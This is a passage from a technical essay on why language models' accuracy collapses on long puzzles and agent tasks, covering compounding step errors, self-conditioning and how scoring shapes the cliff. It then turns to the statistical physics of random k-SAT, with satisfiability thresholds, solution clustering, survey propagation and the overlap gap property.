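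The type of mistake supports the same conclusion. When Ramezanali and colleagues looked more closely at Llama 4 Maverick, they found that it invented few rooms or facts but left out many actions, such as a detour to fetch a key. Leaving out part of a route is more like a planning failure than a random slip in carrying out a move.

### Measuring step accuracy separately

Testers can measure p directly instead of guessing it from the curve. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) asked language models for one Tower of Hanoi move at a time. Each request was a fresh call containing the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. Errors were rare enough that GPT-4.1 mini, with repeated votes on every move, solved the puzzle with 20 disks.

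More disks therefore do not make a single move noticeably harder when the model is given the position and the method. In one long answer, the model must also track the position on its own while the text it attends to grows. Errors from those extra demands show up as the difference between the score p^L predicts and the model's actual score.

Because probabilities multiply, their logarithms add, so evaluators can use them to divide the loss in accuracy between single-move errors and the demands of a long answer. Suppose a model makes one error per thousand moves in single-move tests but solves only 18% of eight-disk puzzles. At that error rate alone, it would solve 77%. Since ln 0.77 is about 15% of ln 0.18, single-move errors account for about 15% of the loss on a logarithmic scale, and the demands of the long answer account for the other 85%.

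This calculation needs many single-move tests. About ten errors in 10,000 tests gives an estimated rate of one per thousand, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.5 to 1.8 per thousand. The tests must also use positions from the full solution, because a model's error rate may be higher or lower on random positions.

### What a test at temperature zero can exclude

Small errors can accumulate over a long task even at temperature zero, because the model's most probable token can be wrong. If it is wrong at one position in every 150, the model will probably make an error somewhere in 255 moves. DeepSeek-R1's collapse at temperature zero therefore counts against just one version of the small-errors explanation, in which the most probable token is always right and errors come only from random sampling.

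Shojaee and colleagues make a better argument from the short puzzles. The reasoning models failed at Checker Jumping with 24 moves and River Crossing with 11, where rare slips have little chance to add up. Step accuracy would have to fall to about 87% on the first puzzle and 75% on the second to produce a 4% success rate, compared with more than 99% for DeepSeek-R1 on Tower of Hanoi. Errors on about one move in eight or one in four are too frequent to be rare slips, so those two collapses need another explanation.

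### Errors that follow errors

Sinha and colleagues argue that the models in the Apple experiment knew the plan, since they followed it correctly for many moves, but failed while executing it. To study execution alone, they designed a task that requires no planning. The model receives a dictionary that maps five-letter words to whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, it gets one or more of the words, looks up their numbers and adds them to a running total.

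They first tested models of different sizes from the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 families, with one word per turn and no thinking text. All but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. At a constant step accuracy of 99%, it would have taken 69 turns to fall that far. The larger models stayed accurate for more turns than the smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

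The accuracy of individual turns also declined as the conversation went on, which could be due to the growing length of the text or the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones and controlled how many were wrong. At turn 100, accuracy was lower than at the start even when all the earlier answers were correct, so length mattered. Accuracy fell further as the proportion of wrong answers rose, an effect they call self-conditioning.

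Very large models without thinking, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 when their earlier answers were all correct, but they still did worse when the history contained errors. Qwen3's thinking models did not get worse, even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their thinking text did not refer back to earlier answers. Prompting models to check their own work did not reliably remove the effect of earlier errors, but deleting older turns from the conversation helped.

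Self-conditioning cannot make a pass-or-fail cliff steeper when a single error fails the attempt and the model cannot recover, because mistakes after the first one do not change the score. It can still lower the number of correct steps or, where recovery is possible, make recovery less likely. The cliff can become steeper if the error rate rises before the first mistake, and the artificial histories with only correct answers measure that rise.

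AI agents' errors cluster in the same way. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (2026) reports that in software engineering, agents got a step wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. For agents operating a computer, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

These figures do not show that one error causes the next, because errors can also cluster when some tasks are harder than others. Suppose half of all tasks have an error rate of 1% per step and the other half 20%, with every error independent. A step that follows an error then has a 19% chance of being wrong, compared with 9% after a correct step, because most errors occur in the hard tasks. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) raises this objection to observational data and treats p^L only as a baseline. Sinha and colleagues avoid the problem by choosing which histories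 contained errors.

Another experiment measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn while getting at least 80% of the totals right. Without thinking text, DeepSeek-V3 failed at four additions, while its thinking version, R1, managed more than 100. GPT-5 reached 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude Sonnet 4, 384 for Grok 4 and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

Assuming constant error rates, GPT-5 made about one error in 9,800 additions and Claude Sonnet 4 one in 1,900. These rates do not apply to Tower of Hanoi, because each move depends on the position left by the previous one, while a model can add a list of numbers in any order. These are 2025 models, so the figures are more useful for showing how far apart the models were than for judging current limits.

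### Agents that fail faster than a constant rate allows

In *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, Mittal (2026) tested nine models on a task in which an agent follows a hidden chain. The agent must inspect each node to find the next, so it cannot plan the route in advance. The chains had 2, 4, 8 or 16 steps. If the error rate per step is constant, the score at 16 steps should be the square of the score at 8.

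| Model | 2 steps | 4 steps | 8 steps | 16 steps | Predicted at 16 from 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% | 76% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 93% | 67% | 0% | 45% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% | 45% |
| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% | 4% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% | 2% |

All the scores are multiples of one-fifteenth, which suggests 15 attempts per cell. A constant error rate of about 4.5% per step best fits the whole row for Qwen2.5-72B. It predicts scores of 91%, 83%, 69% and 48%, but the real scores start higher and end much lower. A model with a 48% chance of success would get two or fewer out of 15 less than 1% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 is closer to the prediction, and with so few attempts its shortfall could be due to chance. The scores for Qwen2.5-7B rise after four steps, which no steadily falling curve can reproduce.

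Mittal concludes that success follows p^L because this curve fitted best in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. The only alternatives tested were a straight line and a threshold, so the best of the three could still be a poor fit. Step accuracy also fell from 58% in the first third of Mittal's long runs to 44% in the last. Part of the decline comes from badly formatted answers and tool calls, which affected 21% of runs and became more common on longer tasks.

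Mittal's projections for other benchmarks need particular caution. They start from an average step accuracy of 61% and give a success rate of 42% at eight steps, but 0.61^8 is only 2%.

Other agent data depart from the formula in both directions. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) compared ten models on tasks of four lengths. Qwen3 30B solved 75.8% of the short tasks. From that rate, the formula predicts 33.0% on tasks about four times as long, but the model solved 22.2%. The average over all ten models fell from 76.3% to 50.5% across the first three lengths, then levelled off at 52.1%. It may have levelled off because the tasks were a mixture of easy and hard ones. As length increased, models would fail the hard tasks first, and the average would then depend on easy tasks with a lower error rate.

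### A formula with a plateau and a long tail

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose a different way for small errors to add up. Before writing each token, a language model computes a vector, a long list of numbers. In their simplified picture, it then writes the token whose own vector is closest. If the computed vector is slightly off, the closest token is usually still the right one, and writing it removes the error. The model writes a wrong token only when the error grows past a threshold.

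Their derivation makes four assumptions:

- On a given task, the model behaves like a small, fixed transformer (the standard design of language models) whose settings differ slightly from those of a perfect one.
- It writes a wrong token exactly when the length of the error vector exceeds a threshold τ.
- The largest error in an answer has q independent components, each drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. The number q stands for the ways in which the model could plausibly go wrong.
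- The variance of each component is σ²c^(2α), where c is the length of the task.

They set α to 1, reasoning that the model gives a little weight to irrelevant earlier tokens. When the text repeats a few symbols many times, these small errors all push in the same direction, so their total grows in proportion to c and its variance in proportion to c^2.

An answer is correct if the squares of the q components add up to less than τ². With r = qσ²/τ² as a measure of noise, the probability is

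a(c) = γ(q/2, q/(2rc^2)) / Γ(q/2)

where γ(x, y) is the integral of t^(x − 1)e^(−t) from 0 to y, and Γ(x) is the same integral from 0 to infinity. For q = 2 the formula simplifies to a(c) = 1 − e^(−1/(rc^2)).

On very long tasks, c is large, so y = q/(2rc^2) is small. Over the short range from 0 to y, e^(−t) is close to 1, so the integral is approximately y^(q/2)/(q/2). Accuracy is then proportional to y^(q/2), and therefore to c^(−q). For a general α the result is c^(−αq). The paper's main text gives c^(−2αq), which has twice the correct exponent, but the expansion in its appendix is right.

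In practice, the formula differs greatly from p^L. The table compares the formula, with q = 2 and r = 0.0001, to an exponential curve chosen to match it at c = 100.

| Length c | Raju and Netrapalli's formula | Exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | almost 100% | 91% |
| 50 | 98% | 80% |
| 100 | 63% | 63% |
| 200 | 22% | 40% |
| 400 | 6% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 1% |
| 4,000 | about 6 in 10,000 | about 1 in 100 million |

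The formula starts flat and then falls more steeply. With q = 2, accuracy drops from 90% to 10% as the length increases by a factor of 4.7, compared with a factor of 22 for a constant error rate. On Tower of Hanoi, a factor of 4.7 is a little over two disks. Small errors can therefore produce a much narrower cliff than p^L allows, provided they build up together. Far beyond the cliff, success is rare but much less rare than the exponential predicts. With 25 attempts at c = 4,000, both curves would almost certainly give a score of zero.

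Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts and usually 200 samples at each length. The eight tasks were list reversal, repeated multiply-and-add steps, finding the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers, Tower of Hanoi, multiplication, and three forms of addition (ordinary, binary, and with a prescribed method). The formula fitted most of the curves well, but they report that a formula assuming a constant, independent error rate did not.

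Their version of Tower of Hanoi always has ten disks, and the model has to write only the first c moves. This varies the length of the answer without changing the puzzle. The prompt supplies an explicit algorithm and labels the disks in random order, so a memorised solution does not help. In the fits, accuracy crosses 50% at about 40 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 70 for Flash and 130 for Pro. The fit for R1 gives an accuracy of about 0.2% at 255 moves, but R1 scored 18.2% at that length in the Apple experiment. Step reliability therefore depends on the prompt and the form of the puzzle as well as on the model.

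Raju and Netrapalli take these results as evidence that noise builds up, not that reasoning collapses, because the model does not have to find a method. Shojaee and colleagues also found that models still failed when given an algorithm, but they saw this as a limit on following logical steps. The two teams agree that execution fails but disagree about whether that is a failure of reasoning.

The good fits are weaker evidence about the cause. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, and setting α to ½ instead of 1 fits equally well on average. Far beyond the measured range, though, the two settings predict different accuracy. For Gemini 2.5 Pro on the multiply-and-add task, predicted accuracy eventually falls roughly as c^(−1) with α = 1, but as c^(−1.85) with α = ½. Some fitted values are also hard to interpret. For Pro's addition with a prescribed method, q is 0.56, which cannot literally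 be a number of ways to go wrong.

A change of prompt provides more direct evidence that Flash had been confusing similar tokens. When it had to label each digit with its place value before multiplying, Flash became more accurate than Pro was with the ordinary prompt, although the new prompt also changed the method of multiplication.

The formula failed completely for ordinary addition with Gemini 2.5 Pro, whose errors followed an erratic pattern. Raju and Netrapalli suspect that Pro switches between methods as the numbers get longer, which would break their first assumption. When they told Pro to use one specific method, the formula fitted again. This supports their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they did not observe which methods Pro had used before.

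### How scoring and the horizontal axis sharpen a curve

The shape of a cliff also depends on how testers score an attempt. In the example with one error per thousand moves, the pass-or-fail score falls from 77% at eight disks to 2% at twelve. If testers instead record the share of the solution the model completes before its first error, the average falls from 88% to 24%. Ramezanali and colleagues call this measure the progress ratio and report it alongside the success rate. A pass-or-fail score is right when a single error ruins the result, but the progress ratio is a better guide to whether the model itself has changed.

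The choice of horizontal axis can have just as much effect. The curve p^L has no cliff when plotted against the number of moves, because it falls fastest at the start and then flattens out. The plateau and drop appear only when it is plotted against the number of disks.

In a puzzle whose solution grows in proportion to N, a constant error rate makes accuracy fall gradually instead of suddenly. DeepSeek-R1's results in Blocks World fit this pattern. It scored 44% at four blocks, and squaring the score each time N doubles predicts about 19% at eight blocks and 4% at sixteen. But the four-block puzzle takes only seven moves, so R1 would have to get about one move in nine wrong, which is not a small error rate.

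Plotting the logarithm of accuracy against the number of steps is more informative. A constant error rate per step gives a straight line. A downward bend means that longer tasks have more errors per step, and an upward bend suggests a mixture of easy and hard instances or a long tail like the one in Raju and Netrapalli's formula.

Researchers had a similar dispute in 2023 about "emergent abilities", skills that seemed to appear suddenly as language models grew larger. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued that many of these jumps came from the choice of score. If all 100 parts of an answer must be right, a steady rise in accuracy per part from 95% to 99% and then 99.9% lifts the score from 0.6% to 37% and then 90%. With a score that gives partial credit, the rise looks much less sudden. The mathematics is the same as for a puzzle cliff, except that p rises while L stays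 fixed. Even if the choice of score makes the jump look sudden, a model that goes from 0.6% to 90% has still become useful for tasks that require a complete answer.

In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Nouha Dziri and colleagues tested language models on multiplication and on finding the largest sum of non-adjacent numbers, and accuracy fell sharply as the problems grew. Raju and Netrapalli recount that this led to the suggestion that transformers cannot combine simple operations into longer ones. They repeated both tasks with models that write out intermediate steps, which provably extends what a transformer can compute. Accuracy still fell with length, but the models succeeded on the shorter problems and their errors followed the two-parameter curve. A general inability to combine operations is therefore unlikely to explain these models' errors. This does not rule out such a limit in the 2023 models,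 which had no comparable training in writing out long chains of steps.

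## Where hard instances lie: the statistical physics of random constraint problems

Accumulated slips can't explain why a model fails a short puzzle such as an 11-trip river crossing. Some short puzzles are hard because even a program that never makes a mistake needs a long search to find the answer. Researchers understand this kind of difficulty best in random k-SAT. Computer scientists use it to compare solvers, and physicists study it because its mathematics resembles that of disordered magnets called spin glasses.

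### A formula with ten variables

A k-SAT formula is a list of constraints, called clauses, on variables that can be true or false. Each clause contains k variables, some of them negated, and it holds if at least one of its k parts is true. Gamarnik (2021), in *The Overlap Gap Property*, gives an example with k = 3, ten variables and four clauses:

- x2 or not x5 or x6
- not x1 or not x2 or x9
- not x6 or x8 or not x10
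- not x3 or x2 or x7

Making x2 true satisfies the first and last clauses, making x1 false satisfies the second, and making x6 false satisfies the third. The other seven variables can then take any values, which gives 2^7 = 128 solutions. In total, 576 of the 1,024 possible assignments are solutions.

To generate a random formula, a tester picks k variables at random for each clause and negates each one with probability one half. The constraint density, written α, is 4/10 = 0.4 in the example. Adding a clause can only remove solutions. Almost all large formulas have a vast number of solutions at low density and none at high density.

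### A bound from the average number of solutions

A short calculation shows roughly where solutions run out. An assignment breaks a 3-SAT clause only if all three parts are false, which is one case in eight. It therefore satisfies all αN clauses of a random formula with probability (7/8)^(αN), where N is the number of variables. There are 2^N assignments, so the average number of solutions is

E = 2^N × (7/8)^(αN)

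For ten variables and four clauses, this gives 600, close to the 576 in the example.

The probability that a formula has at least one solution can't exceed the average number of solutions, E. If α is above ln 2 / ln(8/7), or about 5.19, E shrinks towards zero as N grows, so almost no large formula has a solution. The satisfiability threshold, the value of α at which large formulas switch from almost always solvable to almost never solvable, is therefore at most about 5.19. Mathematicians call this a first-moment bound because it uses only the average.

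The real threshold is lower than the average number of solutions suggests. With 100 variables and a density of 4.29, the calculated average is about 170,000 solutions per formula. Yet when Lundow and Markström (2017) generated millions of formulas of this size for *Revisiting the cavity-method threshold for random 3-SAT*, half of those at that density had no solution, so the other half must have averaged about 340,000 each. Solutions come in large batches, so the average can stay high even at densities where most formulas have none.

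The bound improves as clauses get longer:

| k | First-moment bound | Threshold predicted by physicists |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5.19 | 4.267 |
| 4 | 10.74 | 9.93 |
| 5 | 21.83 | 21.12 |
| 6 | 44.01 | 43.4 |

If the prediction is right, the bound is 22% too high for k = 3 but only slightly more than 1% too high for k = 6.

### What physicists predicted and mathematicians proved

The predictions come from the cavity method, which physicists developed for spin glasses. It compares a formula with the same formula with one clause removed. The variables in that clause are usually far apart in the network of remaining clauses, so the simplest version of the method treats them as independent. This assumption fails near the threshold, so a refined version applies it separately within each group of similar solutions. Mertens, Mézard and Zecchina used the refined version to calculate thresholds for various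 k in *Threshold Values of Random K-SAT from the Cavity Method*.

Ding, Sly and Sun (2014), in *Proof of the satisfiability conjecture for large k*, proved the prediction for long clauses. Whenever k is at least some constant k₀, there is a density α_sat such that, for every ε > 0, the probability that a random formula has a solution tends to 1 at density α_sat − ε and to 0 at density α_sat + ε as N tends to infinity. This threshold equals the value physicists had calculated.

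This theorem does not cover k = 3, the case testers use most. An older theorem by Ehud Friedgut shows that the switch becomes sharp for every k ≥ 2, but not that its location settles at a fixed value as N grows. According to Lundow and Markström, Ding and colleagues do not expect their proof to extend all the way to k = 3.

Simulations cast some doubt on the third decimal of the 3-SAT prediction. Lundow and Markström found that the density at which half the formulas have a solution falls steadily with size, from 4.2897 at 100 variables to 4.2661 at 200 and about 4.262 at 375. The last two values are already below the predicted limit of 4.26675, and if the density keeps falling, the true threshold is at most 4.262. Physicists may have made a numerical error (an earlier calculation gave 4.256, until they found that the result depended on the random number generator), or the cavity method may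 be slightly wrong for k = 3. The discrepancy hardly matters for designing tests, because a difference of 0.005 in density is only half a clause in a formula with 100 variables.

### Easy, hard, easy

Hard instances turned out to cluster around the same density. *Where the Really Hard Problems Are* (Cheeseman, Kanefsky and Taylor, 1991) started from the observation that randomly chosen instances of NP-complete problems were often easy in practice, even though nobody knows a method that is fast on every instance of such a problem.

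One of their test problems was to find a Hamilton circuit, a closed route that visits every point of a network exactly once. They generated random networks with different numbers of links and ran a backtracking search, which extends a route step by step and retreats when it gets stuck. Networks with many links have many circuits, and the search soon found one. In sparse networks the search hit dead ends early, so it quickly established that there was no circuit. The search took longest in between, where the probability of a circuit drops to almost zero. Networks in that range have many near-solutions that differ greatly from one another, and the search follows them a long way before turning back.

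Cheeseman and colleagues saw the same pattern in graph colouring, where linked points must get different colours. Earlier researchers had reported that random graphs were almost always easy to colour. The team explained that most of those graphs were far from the critical number of links or became trivial after simple reductions, such as deleting points with too few links to affect whether the graph could be coloured. A random sample of instances may therefore reveal little about the hard ones.

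Mitchell, Selman and Levesque (1992), in *Hard and Easy Distributions of SAT Problems*, showed how the difficulty of random 3-SAT depends on the number of clauses per variable. They used a version of the Davis–Putnam procedure, the standard search method for SAT. It gives one variable a value, simplifies the remaining clauses, and repeats until it finds a solution or a contradiction. If it finds a contradiction, it goes back and tries the other value. The search took the most steps at about 4.3 clauses per variable, close to where half of the formulas have a solution. It finished much sooner when there were fewer or more clauses per variable.

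A problem can have a threshold without having hard instances. Random 2-SAT has a proven threshold at a density of exactly 1, but fast methods solve every 2-SAT formula. Hard instances can also occur away from the threshold. Gent and Walsh (1994) found rare instances in the supposedly easy region that took far more work than typical ones at the threshold. "Easy" and "hard" here therefore describe typical instances for a particular kind of solver.

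They are also relative terms. A formula with 20 variables has only 1,048,576 possible assignments, which a computer can try in seconds. Lundow and Markström solved four million formulas at each density for sizes from 100 to 200 variables. So even near the peak, ordinary software immediately solves any formula short enough to fit in a language model's prompt.

### Why small instances blur the threshold

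With only ten or twenty variables, the share of solvable formulas falls gradually, and the fall is centred at a higher density than the threshold. Scott Kirkpatrick and Bart Selman described this with finite-size scaling, a technique from the physics of phase transitions, in *Critical behavior in the satisfiability of random boolean expressions* (1994). Kirkpatrick, Gyorgyi and colleagues (1993), in *The Statistical Mechanics of k-Satisfaction*, a companion paper, give the details. They replace the density with a rescaled variable:

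y = N^(1/ν) × (α − α_c)/α_c

Here α_c is the threshold for infinitely large formulas and ν controls how quickly the transition sharpens as formulas grow. With α_c = 4.17 and ν = 1.5, the 3-SAT curves for 12 to 100 variables fell on one curve when the team plotted them against y. If that is right, the width of the transition is proportional to N^(−2/3), so a formula with eight times as many variables has a transition a quarter as wide. The density at which half the formulas have a solution is then about 4.17 + 3.1 × N^(−2/3).

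| Variables | 50% point from this fit | 50% point measured by Lundow and Markström |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.84 | |
| 50 | 4.40 | |
| 100 | 4.31 | 4.290 |
| 200 | 4.26 | 4.266 |
| 375 | 4.23 | 4.262 |

The fit shows how much small formulas differ from large ones. A tester who generates formulas with ten variables and a density of 4.27, expecting them to be at the threshold, will mostly get formulas that have solutions.

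The table also shows that the fit is good at small sizes but gets worse as formulas grow. At 375 variables it is too low by about 0.03, and its limit of 4.17 is well below the cavity prediction. Mathematicians later proved that the transition can't narrow faster than N^(−1/2) for large N, which rules out the fitted rate of N^(−2/3).

Lundow and Markström illustrate this danger with 2-SAT, whose threshold is known to be 1. They fitted a simple polynomial in 1/N to the 50% points for 100 to 250 variables. The curve matched the data well but gave a threshold of 1.15. They recovered the true value only with data for up to about a million variables and a fit based on the right power of N. Anyone who extrapolates a language model's accuracy curve from small puzzles runs the same risk, usually with much less data.

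In a phase transition, strictly defined, some quantity jumps at a fixed point as the system becomes infinitely large, and in finite systems the change gets narrower as size grows. Performance cliffs usually don't meet this definition. For example, if a model has constant accuracy per step, its success rate on a task of L steps is 2^(−L/H), where H is the number of steps it completes half the time. A more accurate model has a larger H, but its curve has exactly the same shape when plotted against L/H. The fall moves to longer tasks without becoming sharper, so calling it a phase transition is only a metaphor.

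### How the solutions break apart

Physicists explain the hard region by how the set of solutions changes before it becomes empty. Each of the 2^N assignments can be pictured as a point, and the distance between two points is the number of variables in which they differ. At low clause density, nearly all solutions belong to one connected mass, and changing a few variables at a time can lead from one solution to almost any other. As clauses are added, this mass breaks up. Krzakala, Montanari and colleagues (2007), in *Gibbs states and the set of solutions of random constraint satisfaction problems*, calculated the densities at which the structure changes.

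| Change | Density for k = 3 | Density for k = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Most solutions split into separate clusters | 3.86 | 9.38 |
| A few clusters hold most of the solutions | 3.86 | 9.547 |
| Solutions disappear | 4.267 | 9.93 |

For k = 4, small clusters already exist at a density of about 8.3, but together they hold a negligible share of the solutions. At 9.38, the bulk of the solutions splits into exponentially many clusters. Solutions within a cluster are close together. To move from one cluster to another, a search has to change a fixed fraction of all the variables and pass through assignments that break many clauses.

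The next change, at 9.547, is called condensation. Let e^(NΣ(s)) be the number of clusters that contain about e^(Ns) solutions each. Together, these clusters hold e^(N(s + Σ(s))) solutions, so most solutions are in clusters whose size maximizes s + Σ(s). This maximum balances size against number, since larger clusters hold more solutions but are rarer. Adding clauses destroys clusters, which lowers Σ. Once Σ reaches zero at the maximum, there are no longer exponentially many clusters of that size, and a handful of the largest clusters contain most of the remaining solutions.

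For k = 3 there is no middle stage, because a few large clusters dominate as soon as the mass breaks up at 3.86. This makes k = 3, which testers use most, the least typical case.

Some variables also freeze. *Inside the clustering threshold for random linear equations* (2013) defines a frozen variable as one that has the same value in every solution of a cluster. Suppose 300 of 1,000 variables are frozen in a cluster. A solver that sets variables one by one and gets just one of those 300 wrong can no longer reach any solution in that cluster, however it sets the rest. For large k, freezing begins before condensation, according to Gamarnik.

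These densities come from cavity calculations, not proofs. Mathematicians have confirmed that clusters exist when k is large, but much of the detailed picture is still a prediction.

### Survey propagation

The picture of clusters led to a better solver. Older message-passing methods, such as belief propagation, treat a formula as a network linking each variable to its clauses. They repeatedly update numbers on the links to estimate the fraction of solutions in which each variable is true. A solver using these estimates sets the variable whose estimate is closest to 0 or 1, simplifies the formula and repeats the process.

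Krzakala and colleagues tested belief propagation on random 4-SAT. At 9.5 clauses per variable, where the solutions have split into clusters but not yet condensed, it found a solution in roughly 40% of attempts. Its success rate was similar at 9.0, before the split, so clustering alone made little difference. It failed at 9.7, past condensation, where distant variables are strongly correlated and its estimates are therefore wrong.

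Marc Mézard, Giorgio Parisi and Riccardo Zecchina introduced survey propagation in *Analytic and Algorithmic Solution of Random Satisfiability Problems* (2002) to deal with such formulas. Its messages are about clusters instead of individual solutions. A clause issues a "warning" to one of its variables if the clause's other variables are all forced to values that break it, so that only this variable can still satisfy it. The message from a clause to a variable, called a survey, is the probability of such a warning. For a 3-SAT clause, that is the chance that both of its other variables are forced the wrong way. *Survey propagation*, a later description of the algorithm, gives the full procedure:

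1. Start with arbitrary surveys between 0 and 1.
2. Update each survey from its neighbours until the numbers stop changing.
3. Set the variable that the surveys push most strongly in one direction.
4. Simplify the formula and repeat.

The method gives each cluster equal weight, whatever its size. Krzakala and colleagues think this is why it works beyond condensation, where a few huge clusters contain most of the solutions. Many small clusters still exist there, and when all clusters count equally, the correlations that make belief propagation fail are weaker.

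Braunstein, Mézard and colleagues report in *Constraint Satisfaction by Survey Propagation* that survey propagation solved random 3-SAT formulas in the hard region close to the threshold. However, the method may never converge, and its failure to find a solution does not prove that there are none. Showing that a formula has no solution requires a complete search or another kind of proof.

### Solvers that stall before solutions run out

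For large k, survey propagation fails well below the satisfiability threshold, despite hopes raised by its success near the 3-SAT threshold. Solutions exist up to a density of about 2^k ln 2, but no known fast algorithm finds them much beyond (2^k/k) ln k. For k = 10, these formulas give roughly 710 and 236, so solutions exist at up to three times the density where solvers begin to fail, and this ratio grows with k.

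For long clauses, difficulty begins far below the satisfiability threshold, near the density where the solutions split into clusters. Samuel Hetterich proved that even survey propagation fails beyond that density when k is large. This contradicts the simplest reading of the easy-hard-easy experiments, that instances are hard because they are close to the threshold.

Whether clusters cause the difficulty is less certain. Gamarnik distinguishes between weak clustering, in which most solutions lie in separate clusters, and strong clustering, in which all of them do. Under weak clustering, a solver might find one of the exceptional solutions that connect the clusters. Something like this seems to happen in the symmetric binary perceptron, where the task is to choose N values, each +1 or −1, so that a set of random weighted sums stays within fixed limits. Nearly all of its solutions are isolated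 from one another, yet algorithms can apparently find some when there are few constraints.

Frozen variables are another possible cause of hardness. One group of physicists built a version of survey propagation that can undo earlier choices, and conjectured that it works until freezing prevents it. The algorithm performs very well for small k. Gamarnik objects that known algorithms fail well before condensation when k is large, and that many hard problems use continuous quantities that cannot freeze in this sense.

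### The overlap gap property

In *Turing in the shadows of Nobel and Abel* (2025), Gamarnik describes clustering as a hypothetical explanation of hardness and the overlap gap property as a provable barrier for certain classes of algorithm. A problem has this property if any two good solutions are either close together or far apart, never at an intermediate distance.

The proof concerns stable algorithms, whose answers change only a little when the input changes a little. Take a random formula A with 1,000 variables and replace all its clauses, one at a time, with new random ones to produce an unrelated formula B. Suppose that any two solutions of formulas along this chain differ in at most 100 variables or in at least 400, and that a solution of A and a solution of B always differ in at least 400. Suppose also that replacing one clause changes the algorithm's answer in at most 50 variables.

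The distance between each answer and the algorithm's answer for A starts at 0 and changes by at most 50 at each step. If every answer is a solution, the distance must end at 400 or more, so at some step it must be strictly between 100 and 400. No solution lies at such a distance, so at least one of the answers is wrong.

This argument uses a version of the gap that holds across a whole chain of formulas, not just within one. Sometimes pairs of solutions don't show a gap at the densities where algorithms stall, but larger groups do, because no group of m solutions can have all its pairwise distances in a certain range. With these refinements, Gamarnik and others have ruled out several kinds of algorithm on problems with the gap:

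- local algorithms, which set each variable by looking only at its neighbourhood in the network;
- algorithms that compute their answers with polynomials of low degree, a broad class that covers many other methods;
- approximate message passing;
- Langevin dynamics, a random search that drifts towards better solutions, if it runs for a limited time;
- a quantum method called QAOA, when it uses only local information.

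The results cover several problems. For random k-SAT with large k, researchers have ruled out low-degree polynomials near the density where known algorithms stall. For several other problems, the gap also appears just where the best algorithms stop improving. This agreement persuaded many researchers that the gap indicates real difficulty, even for algorithms the proofs don't cover.

### Easy problems that look hard

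Random XORSAT gives a reason to doubt that conclusion. It resembles k-SAT, but each clause fixes whether an odd or even number of its k variables are true. For k = 3, the solutions split into clusters at a density of about 0.818 and disappear at about 0.918, according to *Introduction to Phase Transitions in Random Optimization Problems* (2007). *The set of solutions of random XORSAT formulae* (2011) describes the clusters rigorously. Variables freeze at the same density where the clusters form, and the problem has the overlap gap property.

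XORSAT is nevertheless easy, because its clauses are linear equations. With 1 for true and 0 for false, if x1 + x2 + x3 is odd and x1 + x2 + x4 is even, adding the two equations cancels x1 and x2 and shows that x3 + x4 is odd. Gaussian elimination, the method taught in school for simultaneous equations, repeats such steps until the answer is clear. The number of steps grows at most as about N^3, whether or not the solutions form clusters. The overlap-gap proof doesn't apply to Gaussian elimination because the method isn't stable. Changing one equation can flip a large share of the values in the answer.

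Researchers mostly treated XORSAT as a special case because of its algebra. *Some easy optimization problems have the overlap-gap property* (Li and Schramm, 2024) gives an example that is harder to dismiss, finding the shortest path between two points in a random network. Two nearly shortest paths are almost always either identical or share very few links. If they shared half their links, they would form a short loop near one of the endpoints, and such loops are rare in random networks. The problem therefore has the overlap-gap property, but it can be solved quickly by breadth-first search, the same method that checks whether a river crossing is possible.

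Li and Schramm also showed that a polynomial of fairly low degree finds the shortest path with probability close to 1. This doesn't contradict the proofs about low-degree polynomials, which usually rule out only algorithms that almost never fail. They leave open algorithms that succeed 90% of the time, which would still be useful. Two months after Li and Schramm's paper first appeared, other researchers strengthened the argument for several problems, including the search for large groups of unlinked points. For those problems, the gap also rules out low-degree algorithms that succeed only a fixed fraction of the time.

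Shortest path differs from random k-SAT in two ways that may explain the exception. It has far fewer near-best solutions, and the probability that a random network has an overlap gap approaches 1 more slowly. Nobody yet knows which difference matters. An overlap gap is therefore firm evidence against the algorithms that the proofs cover, but weaker evidence about other methods, since a solver that uses hidden structure may solve the instance easily.

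### Worst-case, typical-case and conjectured hardness

A tester who says that a puzzle is hard for any solver could mean several things. One is worst-case hardness, which concerns the most difficult instances in a family. 3-SAT is NP-complete, so if P ≠ NP, no algorithm can solve every 3-SAT formula in polynomial time. Whether P equals NP is still an open question, and even a proof that they differ would not show that random formulas at a given density are hard, because the hard cases might be extremely rare.

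Gamarnik illustrates the difference with the problem of finding the largest clique in a network, meaning the largest group of people who all know one another. If P ≠ NP, no fast algorithm can come close to the largest clique in every network. But in a random network where any two people know each other with probability one half, a simple method finds a clique about half the size of the largest. Richard Karp pointed this out in 1976 and challenged others to do better. In 2021, Gamarnik still called the lack of progress embarrassing.

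Typical-case hardness is the difficulty of randomly drawn instances, which is the kind that matters for a benchmark built from random formulas. The evidence for it is measured running times and proofs that particular classes of algorithm fail. For a few problems, including some used in cryptography, mathematicians have shown that a fast method for random instances would give a fast method for all instances. Gamarnik considers such a result out of reach for random clique problems with current techniques.

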